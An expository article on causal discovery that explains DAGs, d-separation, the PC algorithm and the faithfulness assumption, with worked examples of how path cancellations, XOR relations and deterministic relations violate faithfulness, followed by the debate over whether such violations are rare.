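# Faithfulness and near-unfaithful distributions in causal discovery

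## Causal graphs, conditional independence and causal discovery

Causal discovery is the inference of cause and effect from data. A discovery method takes measurements of several variables and returns a graph whose arrows run from causes to their effects. Researchers in biology, medicine, climate science and neuroscience use such methods, mostly where experiments would be difficult or expensive. The data are therefore usually observational, meaning they are collected without interfering with the system.

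Correlation alone is not enough to identify causal structure. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) gives the example of two genes whose activity has the same strong correlation with a trait. Knocking out gene A lowers the trait because the gene influences it, while knocking out gene B leaves the trait unchanged because the two only share a cause. With three or more variables, different causal structures can leave different patterns of independence in the data. To infer a graph from these patterns, most methods assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data reflects a missing connection in the graph. This assumption fails when effects along different paths cancel, and in a finite sample a near-cancellation can look just like an exact one.

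### Graphs and linear equations

A directed acyclic graph (DAG) has one node per variable and arrows between some of the nodes, and following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. An arrow from X to Y means that X is a direct cause of Y, and X is called a parent of Y. Two variables with an arrow between them are adjacent. A path is a sequence of distinct variables, each adjacent to the next, regardless of the arrows' directions. If all the arrows on a path from X point away from X, the path is directed, and the variables it reaches are descendants of X.

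A variable inside a path is a collider on that path if the arrows on both sides point into it, like Z in X → Z ← Y. The same variable can be a collider on one path and not on another. In a graph from *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (Chernozhukov, Hansen and colleagues, 2024), D is a collider on Z → D ← X but not on Z → D → Y.

A DAG shows which variables influence which, but not how strongly. A linear structural equation model adds the strengths: each variable equals a weighted sum of its parents plus a noise term of its own, and a weight of zero means no arrow. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, work through a case with three variables and all three possible connections:

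X1 = e1,  X2 = a12·X1 + e2,  X3 = a13·X1 + a23·X2 + e3

The noise terms e1, e2 and e3 are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The equations are one-way assignments, so raising X2 by one unit from outside the system raises X3 by a23 and leaves X1 unchanged.

X1 affects X3 directly, which contributes a13, and through X2, which contributes a12·a23 because weights multiply along a path. Substituting the second equation into the third gives X3 = (a13 + a12·a23)·X1 + a23·e2 + e3, so the covariance of X1 and X3 is the sum of the two contributions, a13 + a12·a23.

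### Conditional independence and the d-separation rule

Two variables are independent if knowing one does not help predict the other. They are conditionally independent given a set of variables S if, when the values of the variables in S are already known, learning one of the two does not help predict the other.

Partial correlation turns this into a number. It is the correlation that remains between two variables after linear regression has removed from each whatever S predicts. With a single conditioning variable k, the partial correlation of i and j is

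ρ(i, j | k) = (ρ(i, j) − ρ(i, k)·ρ(j, k)) / √((1 − ρ(i, k)²)·(1 − ρ(j, k)²))

If variables are jointly normal, zero partial correlation is equivalent to conditional independence. Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008) base their version of causal discovery on this standard fact in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*. The equivalence can fail when the variables are not jointly normal. For example, a standard normal variable has zero correlation with its square, even though it completely determines the square.

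The d-separation rule says which conditional independences a DAG implies. A set S blocks a path in either of two situations:

- the path contains a non-collider that belongs to S;
- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants belongs to S.

If S blocks every path between X and Y, then S d-separates them.

Setting one coefficient of the three-variable model to zero produces each of the elementary cases. With a13 = 0, the model is the chain X1 → X2 → X3. Its only path between X1 and X3 goes through X2, a non-collider, so the path is open when S is empty and blocked when S = {X2}. With a23 = 0, the model is the fork X2 ← X1 → X3, and conditioning on the common cause X1 blocks the path between its two effects. For example, countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head. National wealth is a plausible X1, in which case the association should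 vanish among equally wealthy countries.

With a12 = 0, the model is the collider X1 → X3 ← X2, and the pattern reverses. The path between X1 and X2 is closed, and conditioning on X3 opens it. Suppose a car fails to start exactly when its battery is flat or its tank is empty, and the two faults occur independently. Among cars that fail to start, the faults are dependent, because a car with a full tank must have a flat battery.

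The numbers below follow from the model's equations with the two remaining coefficients set to one. "Ends" are the outer variables of each path.

| Structure | Zero coefficient | Correlation of the ends | Partial correlation given the middle variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain X1 → X2 → X3 | a13 | 0.58 | 0 |
| Fork X2 ← X1 → X3 | a23 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Collider X1 → X3 ← X2 | a12 | 0 | −0.50 |

Under the Markov condition, every d-separation in the graph implies a conditional independence in the distribution. Equivalently, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents. A linear model satisfies the condition if its graph has no cycles and its noise terms are independent of one another. An unmeasured common cause of two variables would make their noise terms dependent. The assumption that no such cause exists is usually called "causal sufficiency".

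Under the Markov condition, variables that are d-separated by a set in the graph are conditionally independent given that set in the distribution. The condition still allows other conditional independencies that do not correspond to any d-separation, and the faithfulness assumption rules these out.

### Graphs that share one independence pattern

The chain X1 → X2 → X3, the reversed chain X1 ← X2 ← X3 and the fork X1 ← X2 → X3 all imply exactly one conditional independence, that of X1 and X3 given X2. Conditional independence alone therefore cannot distinguish them, however much observational data is available.

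Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, show that the chains X1 → X2 → X3 and X1 ← X2 ← X3 and the fork X1 ← X2 → X3 cannot be distinguished by any test on the joint distribution, including independence tests. By Bayes' rule, P(X1)·P(X2 | X1) = P(X2)·P(X1 | X2), so anyone who has the parameters of the first chain can compute parameters for the fork that yield the same joint distribution. The collider X1 → X2 ← X3 differs from all three because it makes X1 and X3 marginally independent but dependent given X2.

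DAGs that imply the same conditional independences form a Markov equivalence class. The skeleton of a DAG is what remains after erasing the arrowheads, and a v-structure is a collider together with two parents that are not adjacent to each other. Verma and Pearl showed that two DAGs are equivalent if and only if they have the same skeleton and the same v-structures.

A completed partially directed acyclic graph (CPDAG) represents the whole class. An edge is an arrow if it has the same direction in every member of the class, and a plain line otherwise. The two chains and the fork share the CPDAG X1 – X2 – X3. The collider is the only member of its class, so its CPDAG keeps both arrows.

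Three variables admit 25 DAGs in all, and these fall into 11 classes. The empty graph is one class. A single edge can sit in three places, which gives three classes of two DAGs each. Two edges can also sit in three places, and each placement gives one class of three DAGs and one lone collider. The remaining six DAGs have all three edges and make up a single class. (For five variables there are already 29,281 DAGs, and for ten about 4 × 10^18, so checking them one by one is soon out of the question.)

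The three-variable model with all its coefficients nonzero belongs to that class of six. Its graph has no missing edge, so it has no v-structure and no d-separation. Chernozhukov and colleagues point out that a graph of this shape therefore has no testable implications. Its CPDAG is a triangle of undirected edges. A method that uses only conditional independence can at best report that each pair of variables is connected, whatever the sample size. Finding the directions requires other information, such as knowing that X1 precedes X2 and X2 precedes X3 in time.

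### The PC algorithm

Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour introduced the PC algorithm, named after their first initials, in 1991. It is the standard constraint-based method, which means it builds the graph from a sequence of conditional independence tests. The version below follows *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning* (Colombo and Maathuis, 2012) and at first assumes that every test result is correct.

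Given data from the chain X1 → X2 → X3, PC starts with a line between every pair of variables, which forms a triangle. It first tests each pair with nothing held fixed. All three pairs are dependent, so all three lines stay. It then tests each adjacent pair given the third variable. X1 and X2 remain dependent given X3, and X2 and X3 remain dependent given X1, but X1 and X3 are independent given X2. PC therefore deletes the line between X1 and X3 and records {X2} as that pair's separating set.

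PC then tries to orient the two remaining edges, X1 – X2 – X3. They form an unshielded triple, meaning that X1 and X3 are not adjacent. PC checks whether X2 is in the separating set it recorded for X1 and X3. If X2 were a collider, conditioning on it would have opened the path between them, so X2 could not have been in any set that separates them. X2 is in the set, so it is not a collider. PC therefore leaves both edges undirected, which gives the correct CPDAG.

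If the true graph is the collider X1 → X3 ← X2, X1 and X2 test as independent in the first round, so PC deletes the line between them and records the empty set as their separating set. The other two lines remain after every later test, leaving the unshielded triple X1 – X3 – X2. Because X3 is not in the separating set, PC draws X1 → X3 ← X2.

In larger graphs, some further arrows follow by elimination. Suppose the graph also has a line X3 – X4, with X4 adjacent to neither X1 nor X2. An arrow from X4 to X3 would create a new v-structure, which the earlier step would have found, so the arrow must run from X3 to X4. Similar rules orient a line when one of its two possible directions would create a cycle.

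With many variables, testing every pair against every possible conditioning set is infeasible. PC draws its conditioning sets only from the current neighbours of the pair and tries small sets first. It can still find a separating set for every pair that is not adjacent in the DAG, because the parents of one of the two variables d-separate the pair, and true parents remain neighbours if no test has erred. Spirtes and his co-authors proved that PC returns exactly the CPDAG of a DAG if the distribution is faithful to that DAG and every independence test gives the correct answer.

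With real data, conditional independence has to be tested from a sample, and the tests can be wrong. For normal data the usual choice is Fisher's z test, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) describes it as the default for continuous variables in most constraint-based software. With n samples and a conditioning set of size s, the test multiplies √(n − s − 3) by the inverse hyperbolic tangent of the sample partial correlation, and compares the absolute value with a normal quantile, 1.96 at the 5% level. PC treats a failure to detect dependence as independence, so with 100 samples and one conditioning variable it deletes a line whenever the absolute sample partial correlation is below roughly 0.20. With 10,000 samples the cut-off is about 0.02.

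Wrongly deleting one edge can also cause further errors. It shrinks the neighbour sets from which PC draws its later conditioning sets, and it records a separating set that may lead PC to mistake a non-collider for a collider. Colombo and Maathuis observed the effects of such errors in data on 5,361 yeast genes from only 63 organisms. They ran PC under 25 random orderings of the variables, which would make no difference if the tests were perfect. Each skeleton had roughly 5,000 edges, of which about 2,000 were unstable, appearing in at most half of the orderings. They propose updating the neighbour sets only after finishing all tests with conditioning sets of a given size. This makes the skeleton independent of the ordering but does not correct mistaken tests.

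### Other families of methods

Score-based methods score each candidate graph by how well it fits the data and search for the best one. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), the log-likelihood at the best-fitting parameters minus (k/2)·log n, where k is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. The best-known search is greedy equivalence search (GES), which moves among equivalence classes instead of single DAGs. GES starts from the empty graph, repeatedly makes the highest-scoring edge insertion until none improves the score, and then does the same with deletions (Ejaz and Bareinboim, 2025, *Less Greedy Equivalence Search*). With unlimited data, GES also recovers the true class, again assuming that the distribution is Markov and faithful to some DAG.

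GES runs no independence tests, but for linear models with normal noise, its scoring behaves much like one. Adding an arrow raises the log-likelihood by −(n/2)·log(1 − r²), where r is the sample partial correlation between the two variables it connects, given the parents already in place. The score then subtracts a penalty of (1/2)·log n for the arrow. At 100 samples, adding the arrow improves the score only if the absolute value of r is above about 0.21, which is close to the cut-off in Fisher's test.

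Neural likelihood methods also optimize a fit to the data, but they model the equations with neural networks and use gradient descent to search over continuous edge weights or probabilities, usually with a penalty on cycles. Amortized methods train a network beforehand on many simulated datasets with known graphs, then use it to predict the graph of a new dataset in one pass.

### Measuring the error of an estimated graph

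To compare methods, researchers simulate data from a known graph and measure how far the estimated graph is from it. The most common measure, according to *Separation-based distance measures for causal graphs* (2024), is the structural Hamming distance (SHD), the number of edge additions, deletions and reversals needed to turn the estimated graph into the true one. This is the number of pairs of variables that do not have the same type of edge in both graphs. A plain line and an arrow are different types, so PC's correct output for the chain, X1 – X2 – X3, is at distance 2 from the DAG X1 → X2 → X3 and at distance 0 from its CPDAG. Published scores are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which of the two was the target.

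SHD also gives every mistake the same weight. Peters and Bühlmann (2013), in *Structural Intervention Distance (SID) for Evaluating Causal Graphs*, compare two estimates of a five-variable graph, one with an extra arrow and one with a reversed arrow. Both have SHD 1. They then use each estimate to predict the effect of intervening on each variable on every other variable, adjusting for the parents of the intervened variable in that estimate. The extra arrow makes none of the 20 predictions wrong, while the reversed arrow can make eight wrong. They also prove that an estimated DAG gives the right effects for every distribution that is Markov to the true graph if and only if the estimate contains all the true arrows. By this standard, an extra arrow is therefore harmless given enough data to estimate the effects, but a missing arrow can lead to wrong predictions.

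## What faithfulness says and how it can fail

PC deletes the line between two variables as soon as it finds a conditioning set that makes them independent. This is correct only if variables with an arrow between them stay dependent under every conditioning set, and the Markov condition does not guarantee that.

Faithfulness does guarantee it. *Causal Razors* (Lam, 2023), which compares the assumptions behind discovery methods, defines both conditions as relations between two sets. I(G) contains the conditional independences that follow from a graph G by d-separation, and I(P) contains those that hold in a distribution P.

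- Markov condition: I(G) ⊆ I(P)
- Faithfulness: I(P) ⊆ I(G)

If both hold, the two sets are equal, so the independences in P determine the d-separations in G. For jointly normal variables, the partial correlation of X and Y given S is then zero exactly when S d-separates them.

Faithfulness is a relation between a distribution and a graph, so the same distribution can be faithful to one DAG and unfaithful to another. When researchers call a distribution "unfaithful" without naming a graph, they mean that it is unfaithful to the true causal graph, which they do not know.

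Without faithfulness, we can infer very little about the causal graph from the data. If a DAG G has an arrow between every pair of variables, I(G) is empty and every distribution satisfies the Markov condition for G. Every possible arrow appears in some DAG of this kind, so the Markov condition alone can never rule out an arrow.

*Detection of Unfaithfulness and Robust Causal Inference* (Zhang and Spirtes, 2008) also discusses minimality, a weaker assumption than faithfulness. Minimality requires that no arrow can be removed from the true graph without breaking the Markov condition. A linear model with noise in every equation and a nonzero weight on every arrow always satisfies it. But minimality leaves most of the structure undetermined, because for every ordering of the variables there is a minimal DAG whose arrows follow that ordering. For example, if the data come from the chain X1 →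 X2 → X3, the DAG with arrows X1 → X3, X1 → X2 and X3 → X2 is minimal, although it contains one false arrow and one reversed arrow. Faithfulness excludes this DAG because X1 and X3 are independent given X2 in the data, but X2 does not d-separate them in the DAG.

### The two parts of faithfulness that PC uses

PC does not need the full faithfulness assumption. In *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference*, Ramsey, Spirtes and Zhang (2006) identify two consequences of faithfulness that the algorithm relies on, one in each of its main steps.

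Adjacency-faithfulness requires two adjacent variables to be dependent given every subset of the other variables. PC relies on this assumption when deleting lines, because it rules out an arrow between two variables after finding a single independence between them.

Orientation-faithfulness concerns unshielded triples X – Y – Z. If Y is a collider, X and Z must be dependent given every set that contains Y. If Y is not a collider, they must be dependent given every set that omits Y. PC relies on this condition to identify colliders. It checks only whether Y is in the one separating set it recorded for X and Z, and that check is conclusive only if Y is in all of their separating sets or in none of them.

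The simplest failure of orientation-faithfulness is a chain A → B → C in which A and C are independent both unconditionally and given B. PC deletes the edge between A and C in its first round and records the empty set as their separating set. Because B is not in that set, PC returns the collider A → B ← C, which has the right skeleton but reverses the arrow between B and C.

The ends of a causal chain can be independent if the middle variable has three values, but not if the chain is linear, because then their covariance is proportional to the product of two nonzero weights. Zhang and Spirtes give an example from McDermott, in which a dog bites the right hand of a terrorist who is about to press a detonator, so he presses it with his left. The bite affects which hand he uses (right, left or neither), which in turn affects whether the building explodes. But if he presses the button with probability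 0.9 whether or not the dog bites him, the explosion is independent of the bite.

This failure is detectable from the distribution alone, because no DAG on three variables implies that A and C are independent both with and without B held fixed while B remains dependent on each of them. Zhang and Spirtes prove more generally that if the Markov condition and adjacency-faithfulness hold, any violation of orientation-faithfulness is detectable. Some later variants of PC detect such violations by looking for two sets that separate the outer variables, one containing the middle variable and the other not.

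The two parts together are still weaker than full faithfulness. In a four-variable chain X → Y → Z → W, the influence of X might disappear in the same way before it reaches W, so that X and W are independent and no other extra independence holds. The distribution is then unfaithful, but PC still returns the correct CPDAG because X and W are neither adjacent nor the ends of an unshielded triple.

### Which covariances can vanish

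In a linear model with normal noise, every extra independence comes from coefficients that happen to cancel. The three-variable model from the previous section is small enough that we can list every possible extra independence. When its three coefficients are nonzero, its graph has no d-separations, so faithfulness requires all six covariances and conditional covariances below to be nonzero.

| Quantity | Value | Zero with all coefficients nonzero? |
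|---|---|---|
| cov(X1, X2) | a12 | Never |
| cov(X1, X3) | a13 + a12·a23 | If a13 = −a12·a23 |
| cov(X2, X3) | a23 + a12·a13 + a12²·a23 | If a23 = −a12·a13 / (1 + a12²) |
| cov(X1, X2) given X3 | (a12 − a13·a23) / var(X3) | If a12 = a13·a23 |
| cov(X1, X3) given X2 | a13 / var(X2) | Never |
| cov(X2, X3) given X1 | a23 | Never |

Uhler and colleagues write the three conditional covariances as polynomials, with the opposite sign and no divisor. These polynomials are, strictly, entries of the inverse covariance matrix, but they are zero at the same coefficient values as the conditional covariances.

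Each row marked "never" contains a single coefficient, so it is zero only if the corresponding arrow is absent. If we knew the causal order was X1, X2, X3, we would need to test only these quantities, and faithfulness would not matter, as Uhler and colleagues note. PC is not given the order, so it has to consider every pair under every conditioning set, including the three combinations in which effects can cancel.

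### An exact cancellation

Let a12 = 0.8, a23 = 0.5 and a13 = −0.4. A one-unit increase in X1 raises X3 by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 through X2 and lowers it by 0.4 directly, so the covariance of X1 and X3 is zero.

| Pair | Correlation | Partial correlation given the third variable |
|---|---|---|
| X1, X2 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| X2, X3 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| X1, X3 | 0 | −0.30 |

Suppose that PC has unlimited data and every test gives the correct answer. In the first round, it finds X1 and X3 independent, deletes the line between them and records the empty set as their separating set. PC never computes the −0.30, because it does not test a pair again after deleting their line. The other two lines survive both rounds, which leaves X1 – X2 – X3. Because X2 is not in the recorded separating set, PC returns X1 → X2 ← X3.

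This graph lacks the arrow X1 → X3 and reverses the arrow X2 → X3. Adjacency-faithfulness is the part of faithfulness that fails. The true graph has no unshielded triple, but PC creates one by wrongly deleting the edge between X1 and X3, and this leads it to reverse X2 → X3.

If a13 were −0.3 instead, nothing would cancel, and PC would return the undirected triangle, which is correct but uninformative. Because of the cancellation, PC returns a graph in which every edge is directed and one edge points the wrong way.

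To see what the error costs, suppose a researcher accepts the collider and estimates its weights by regressing X2 on X1 and X3. The result is

X2 = 0.8·X1 + 0.4·X3 + noise

Under this model, raising X3 by one unit would raise X2 by 0.4, but it would actually leave X2 unchanged. The model also implies that changing X2 has no effect on X3, although raising X2 by one unit raises X3 by 0.5. If X2 were the dose of a drug and X3 a measure of recovery, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the drug has no effect on recovery.

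More data would not reveal the mistake. If X1 has a variance of 1, X3 a variance of 1.25 and the noise in X2 a variance of 0.8, the collider model has the same variances and covariances as the true model. Since all the variables are normal, the two models have the same distribution. The only independence in that distribution is between X1 and X3, which is exactly what the collider implies, so the distribution is faithful to the wrong graph.

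Score-based search makes the same error. The collider fits the data as well as the true graph and has one arrow fewer, so it gets a better BIC score. Minimality does not rule out the collider either, because both graphs are minimal. Correcting the error requires information from outside the distribution, such as the order of the variables in time, the result of an experiment, or the knowledge that all three noise terms have the same variance.

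*A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (Marx, Gretton and Mooij, 2020) takes the standard real-life example from Hesslow (1976). Birth control pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the distribution would be faithful to Pills → Pregnancy ← Thrombosis. Nobody would believe that thrombosis causes pregnancy, but people would take the same mistake for a finding if the variables were three little-studied genes.

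### The other two cancellations

The covariance of X2 and X3 is zero when the effect of X2 on X3 offsets the association that X1 creates as their common cause. Let X1 be the severity of an illness, X2 the treatment and X3 recovery, with a12 = 0.5, a13 = −0.5 and a23 = 0.2. The treatment helps, but sicker patients get more of it and recover less well, and overall treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. PC deletes the line between them and returns X2 → X1 ← X3, which reverses both remaining arrows and makes treatment and recovery causes of severity.

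The conditional covariance of X1 and X2 given X3 vanishes when a12 = a13·a23, for example with a12 = 0.4, a13 = 0.8 and a23 = 0.5. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025), a study of neural discovery methods, illustrates unfaithfulness with this condition. X1 and X2 are positively related, and both raise X3. Conditioning on X3 opens the path through this collider and adds a negative association that exactly offsets the direct effect. PC therefore deletes the edge between X1 and X2 in its second round, records {X3} as the separating set, and returns X1 – X3 – X2 without arrowheads. In the true graph, both remaining edges point into X3. The returned class excludes that arrangement, so every DAG in it has at least one arrow reversed.

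### When a cancellation leaves traces

In all three cases the distribution is faithful to some wrong graph, but longer paths can make a cancellation detectable. Zhang and Spirtes (2015), in *The three faces of faithfulness*, consider a graph with an indirect path X1 → X2 → W → X3 and a direct arrow X1 → X3 whose effects cancel. PC deletes the line between X1 and X3 and returns the undirected chain X1 – X2 – W – X3. If this chain were right, X2 and X3 would be independent given W. They are not, because X1 is a common cause of both. A researcher who checked the returned graph against the data would therefore find a mismatch. This distribution is not faithful to any DAG.

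Sometimes the PC algorithm's steps produce contradictory arrows. Suppose the pills act on thrombosis only through pregnancy and a blood-clotting chemical, and the two paths cancel. PC correctly deletes the line between pills and thrombosis, because there is no arrow between them, but it records the empty set as the separating set. The collider rule then gives arrows from thrombosis into both pregnancy and the chemical. The same rule, applied to pregnancy, thrombosis and the chemical, correctly gives the opposite arrows. This contradiction reveals a violation of orientation-faithfulness.

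According to Zhang and Spirtes's 2008 paper, every undetectable failure involves cancellation among multiple connections between two variables. The failures below have other causes and are usually easier to detect than to fix.

### XOR relations

XOR is short for "exclusive or", a relation in which the effect depends on whether two causes differ. Zhang and Spirtes adapt an example of Pearl's with two fair coins and a bell. The bell rings with probability 0.2 if the coins match and 0.8 if they differ. The true graph is Coin 1 → Bell ← Coin 2, and the joint probabilities are as follows.

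| Coin 1 | Coin 2 | Bell rings | Bell silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Heads | Tails | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Tails | Heads | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Tails | Tails | 0.05 | 0.20 |

When coin 1 lands heads, the bell rings half the time (0.05 + 0.20 out of 0.5), and the same is true when it lands tails. The bell is therefore independent of coin 1 and, by symmetry, of coin 2. The coins are also independent of each other. But the three variables are not jointly independent, because two heads and a ring occur together with probability 0.05, and joint independence would require 0.125.

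Only one path leads from each coin to the bell, so no paths cancel here. Coin 1 has a strong effect on the bell, but its direction depends on coin 2. If coin 2 shows heads, changing coin 1 from heads to tails raises the chance of a ring from 0.2 to 0.8. If coin 2 shows tails, the same change lowers it from 0.8 to 0.2. These two effects average to zero because coin 2 is fair. If coin 2 landed heads 60% of the time, the bell would ring with probability 0.44 after heads on coin 1 and 0.56 after tails, and a large enough sample would reveal the dependence. Experimenters deliberately create causes with exactly even odds when they assign two treatments by independent coin flips.

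PC first tests the three pairs of variables, finds each pair independent and deletes every edge. It therefore never runs the tests that condition on the third variable, any of which would have shown strong dependence. The empty graph it returns violates even the Markov condition, because it implies that all three variables are jointly independent when they are not. A single test of joint independence would detect the error.

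Finding the error does not reveal the graph, because the table is symmetric in that any one of its three variables can be computed from the other two with 80% accuracy. Marx and colleagues point out that any variable in such a triple could be the collider, and without further information nothing favours the bell. They also describe a continuous version, in which X and Z are standard normal and Y has the sign of their product and a random magnitude. Jointly normal variables cannot produce the pattern, because for them pairwise independence implies joint independence.

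The same construction extends to more causes. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (Lee, Krishnamoorthy and Piatkowski, 2026) uses three fair coins, coded 0 and 1, and an effect Y that indicates with 90% accuracy whether their sum is odd. Y is independent of each coin and of any two coins together, because every combination of values of Y and two coins has probability 1/8. The dependence appears only in a test that includes all four variables. A method that looked for XOR relations among triples would therefore miss it, and the number of groups of variables to examine grows quickly with group size.

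### Deterministic relations

A deterministic relation has no noise term, so the causes fix the effect completely. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of body mass index, which is weight divided by the square of height. Relations like this violate faithfulness whenever the determined variable has an effect of its own.

Take the chain X1 → X2 → X3 with X2 = f(X1). Given X1, the variable X2 is a constant, and a constant is independent of everything. X2 and X3 are therefore independent given X1, despite the arrow between them. X1 and X3 are independent given X2, as the Markov condition requires. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, describe the result: PC deletes both lines that lead to X3 and leaves it unconnected, even though it depends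 on both of the other variables. (If f is linear, the partial correlation of X2 and X3 given X1 does not even exist, because its formula becomes zero divided by zero.)

The same problem arises with body mass index in a dataset that also records weight, height and blood pressure. Even if the index directly caused blood pressure, it would be independent of blood pressure given weight and height, and a method that relies on this independence would delete the arrow from the index to blood pressure.

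Determinism can also make non-adjacent variables independent when the graph does not imply it. Suppose X1 determines X2, which is a common cause of X3 and X4. By d-separation, X3 and X4 are independent given X2. Conditioning on X1 fixes X2, so they are independent given X1 too, although X1 does not block the path between them in the graph. This violates orientation-faithfulness, because X3 – X2 – X4 is an unshielded triple without a collider, and {X1} is a separating set that omits X2.

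Li and colleagues, following earlier work by Glymour, state that determinism creates an extra independence between two variables only when the conditioning set determines one of them or determines another set that d-separates them. Someone who knows which relations are deterministic can therefore work out the extra independences from the graph. Unlike a path cancellation, which disappears if one coefficient changes slightly, these independences do not depend on particular parameter values. In the deterministic chain, X2 and X3 are independent given X1 whatever the function f and however strongly X2 affects X3.

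## Is unfaithfulness too rare to matter?

In the cancellation example from the previous section, X1 and X3 are uncorrelated if a13 is −0.4, but not if it is −0.41. The standard defence of faithfulness is that real coefficients have no reason to land on such values. As an argument it runs as follows:

1. The parameters that make a distribution unfaithful to its graph solve polynomial equations.
2. The solutions of these equations have zero volume in the space of all parameters.
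3. The parameters of real systems come from a probability distribution with a density, which gives zero probability to any region of zero volume.
4. So exact unfaithfulness has probability zero.

Premises 1 and 2 are theorems. Premise 3 is an assumption about the world, and most of the dispute is about whether it is true.

### The measure-zero theorems

Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines proved the first two premises for linear models with normal noise in their 1993 book *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. Meek (1995), in *Strong completeness and faithfulness in Bayesian networks*, proved them for variables with finitely many values. Both theorems fix a DAG and consider every parameter setting it allows, meaning the weights and noise variances of a linear model or the conditional probability tables of a discrete one. The unfaithful settings have Lebesgue measure zero. (Lebesgue measure extends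 length, area and volume to any number of dimensions.)

The equations are easiest to see in the linear case, where every covariance is a sum of products of weights and noise variances. For discrete variables, X and Y are independent given Z when

P(x, y, z)·P(z) − P(x, z)·P(y, z) = 0

for all values x, y and z, and each of these probabilities is a sum of products of table entries. Take the two coins and the bell from the previous section, and let q be the probability that coin 2 lands heads. The bell rings with probability 0.8 − 0.6q after heads on coin 1 and 0.2 + 0.6q after tails. The difference is 0.6 − 1.2q, which is zero only at q = 0.5.

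For every two variables that a set S fails to d-separate, the proof needs at least one parameter setting that makes them dependent given S. Otherwise the equation for their independence would hold for all parameters and exclude none. In the simplest linear case, S is empty and a path without colliders joins the two variables. Setting every weight off that path to zero leaves a covariance proportional to the product of the weights on it, which is not zero. Boeken, Forré and Mooij (2024) point out in *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* that Meek's argument for discrete variables relied on a property that binary distributions do not always have. Meek gave a correct proof in 1998.

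A polynomial in one unknown has finitely many roots unless it is zero everywhere. With several unknowns, fixing all but one leaves finitely many roots for almost every choice of the fixed values, so the full set of roots has no volume (measure zero). For example, the solutions of a13 = −a12·a23 form a surface in three-dimensional space. A graph has only finitely many possible extra independences, and a finite union of measure-zero sets also has measure zero.

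It also follows that every DAG has faithful distributions, since otherwise the unfaithful parameters would fill the whole space.

Meek notes that the conclusion holds for any parameter distribution with a density, not just the uniform. Such a distribution can still be concentrated near unfaithful values, so the conclusion rules out little. Suppose a12 = 0.8 and a23 = 0.5, and that a13 is normally distributed around −0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.001. An exact cancellation has probability zero, yet about 95% of the time the correlation between X1 and X3 is below 0.002 in absolute value. PC's cut-off becomes that small only when the sample exceeds about a million. Meek concluded that the interesting issues for learning from data concern near violations.

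### Distributions without a fixed formula

Both theorems apply only to models with finitely many parameters. If we assume no formula for how a variable depends on its parents, the possible distributions form an infinite-dimensional space, and such spaces have no standard counterpart of volume. Boeken and colleagues instead use total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions assign to the same event. They prove that the faithful distributions form an open and dense set among all distributions that satisfy the Markov condition for a given DAG. The set is open because a faithful distribution stays faithful under any small enough change, and dense because there are faithful distributions arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one.

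Openness follows from a theorem by Lauritzen. If every distribution in a sequence has a certain conditional independence and the sequence converges in total variation, the limit has that independence too. Distributions with an extra independence therefore cannot come arbitrarily close to one that lacks it.

To show density, we start with a distribution P0 that has an extra independence and a distribution P1 that lacks it, both Markov to the same graph. For each variable, we mix its conditional distributions given its parents, with weight 1 − λ on P0's and λ on P1's. Mixing the joint distributions directly would not work, because the choice between P0 and P1 would act as an unmeasured common cause. The extra independence holds in the resulting distribution exactly when certain polynomial equations in λ hold. At least one of these equations fails at λ = 1, so that equation has finitely many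 solutions, and the independence is absent for every small enough positive λ. By making λ small, we can also bring the resulting distribution as close to P0 as we like.

The independence can still return at a larger λ. In one of the paper's examples, X and Y always have the same sign under P0 and always have opposite signs under P1. X and Y are dependent under each distribution but independent under an equal mixture of the two.

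The theorem does not establish how probable unfaithfulness is, because an open and dense set can have small measure. Boeken and colleagues mention an open and dense subset of the interval from 0 to 1 that leaves out a set of length one half. They show that unfaithful parameters are negligible both topologically and in measure for a broad class of parametric models, which includes the linear normal and discrete ones. Their results also cover graphs with unmeasured variables, but the question is open for models with feedback loops.

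### Systems that cancel for a reason

Andersen (2013), in *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, compares unfaithful parameters to rational numbers. The rationals have measure zero among the real numbers, but we encounter them all the time because we do not draw numbers at random. She argues that causal systems do not get their parameters at random either, and that some survive, and become worth studying, because their parameters balance.

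Andersen says the measure-zero proof assumes that all parameter values are equally probable, but Meek needed only a weaker assumption. Her objection still applies to that weaker assumption. If some process keeps a13 exactly equal to −a12·a23, the three coefficients always lie on the surface of cancellations and have no joint density, so premise 3 is false. If the process keeps them only approximately equal, premise 3 can be true, but the density is concentrated near that surface, as in the numerical example above.

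Her main case is sea slugs in estuaries, where salinity changes with the tides and seasons. Salt water affects the slug's cells in several ways, but the slug can seal off its mantle, and two ion pumps in its muscle cells together keep the internal balance steady. Slugs with badly matched mechanisms died, so the survivors have mechanisms that nearly cancel the effect of outside salinity. A researcher who did not already know that salinity matters to slugs might find no dependence and conclude that it has no effect.

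How complete the cancellation is depends on what one measures. The physiologists Andersen quotes found that sodium and potassium concentrations in the cells both fall at low salinity and rise at high salinity, so a dataset that recorded each ion separately might still reveal the connection.

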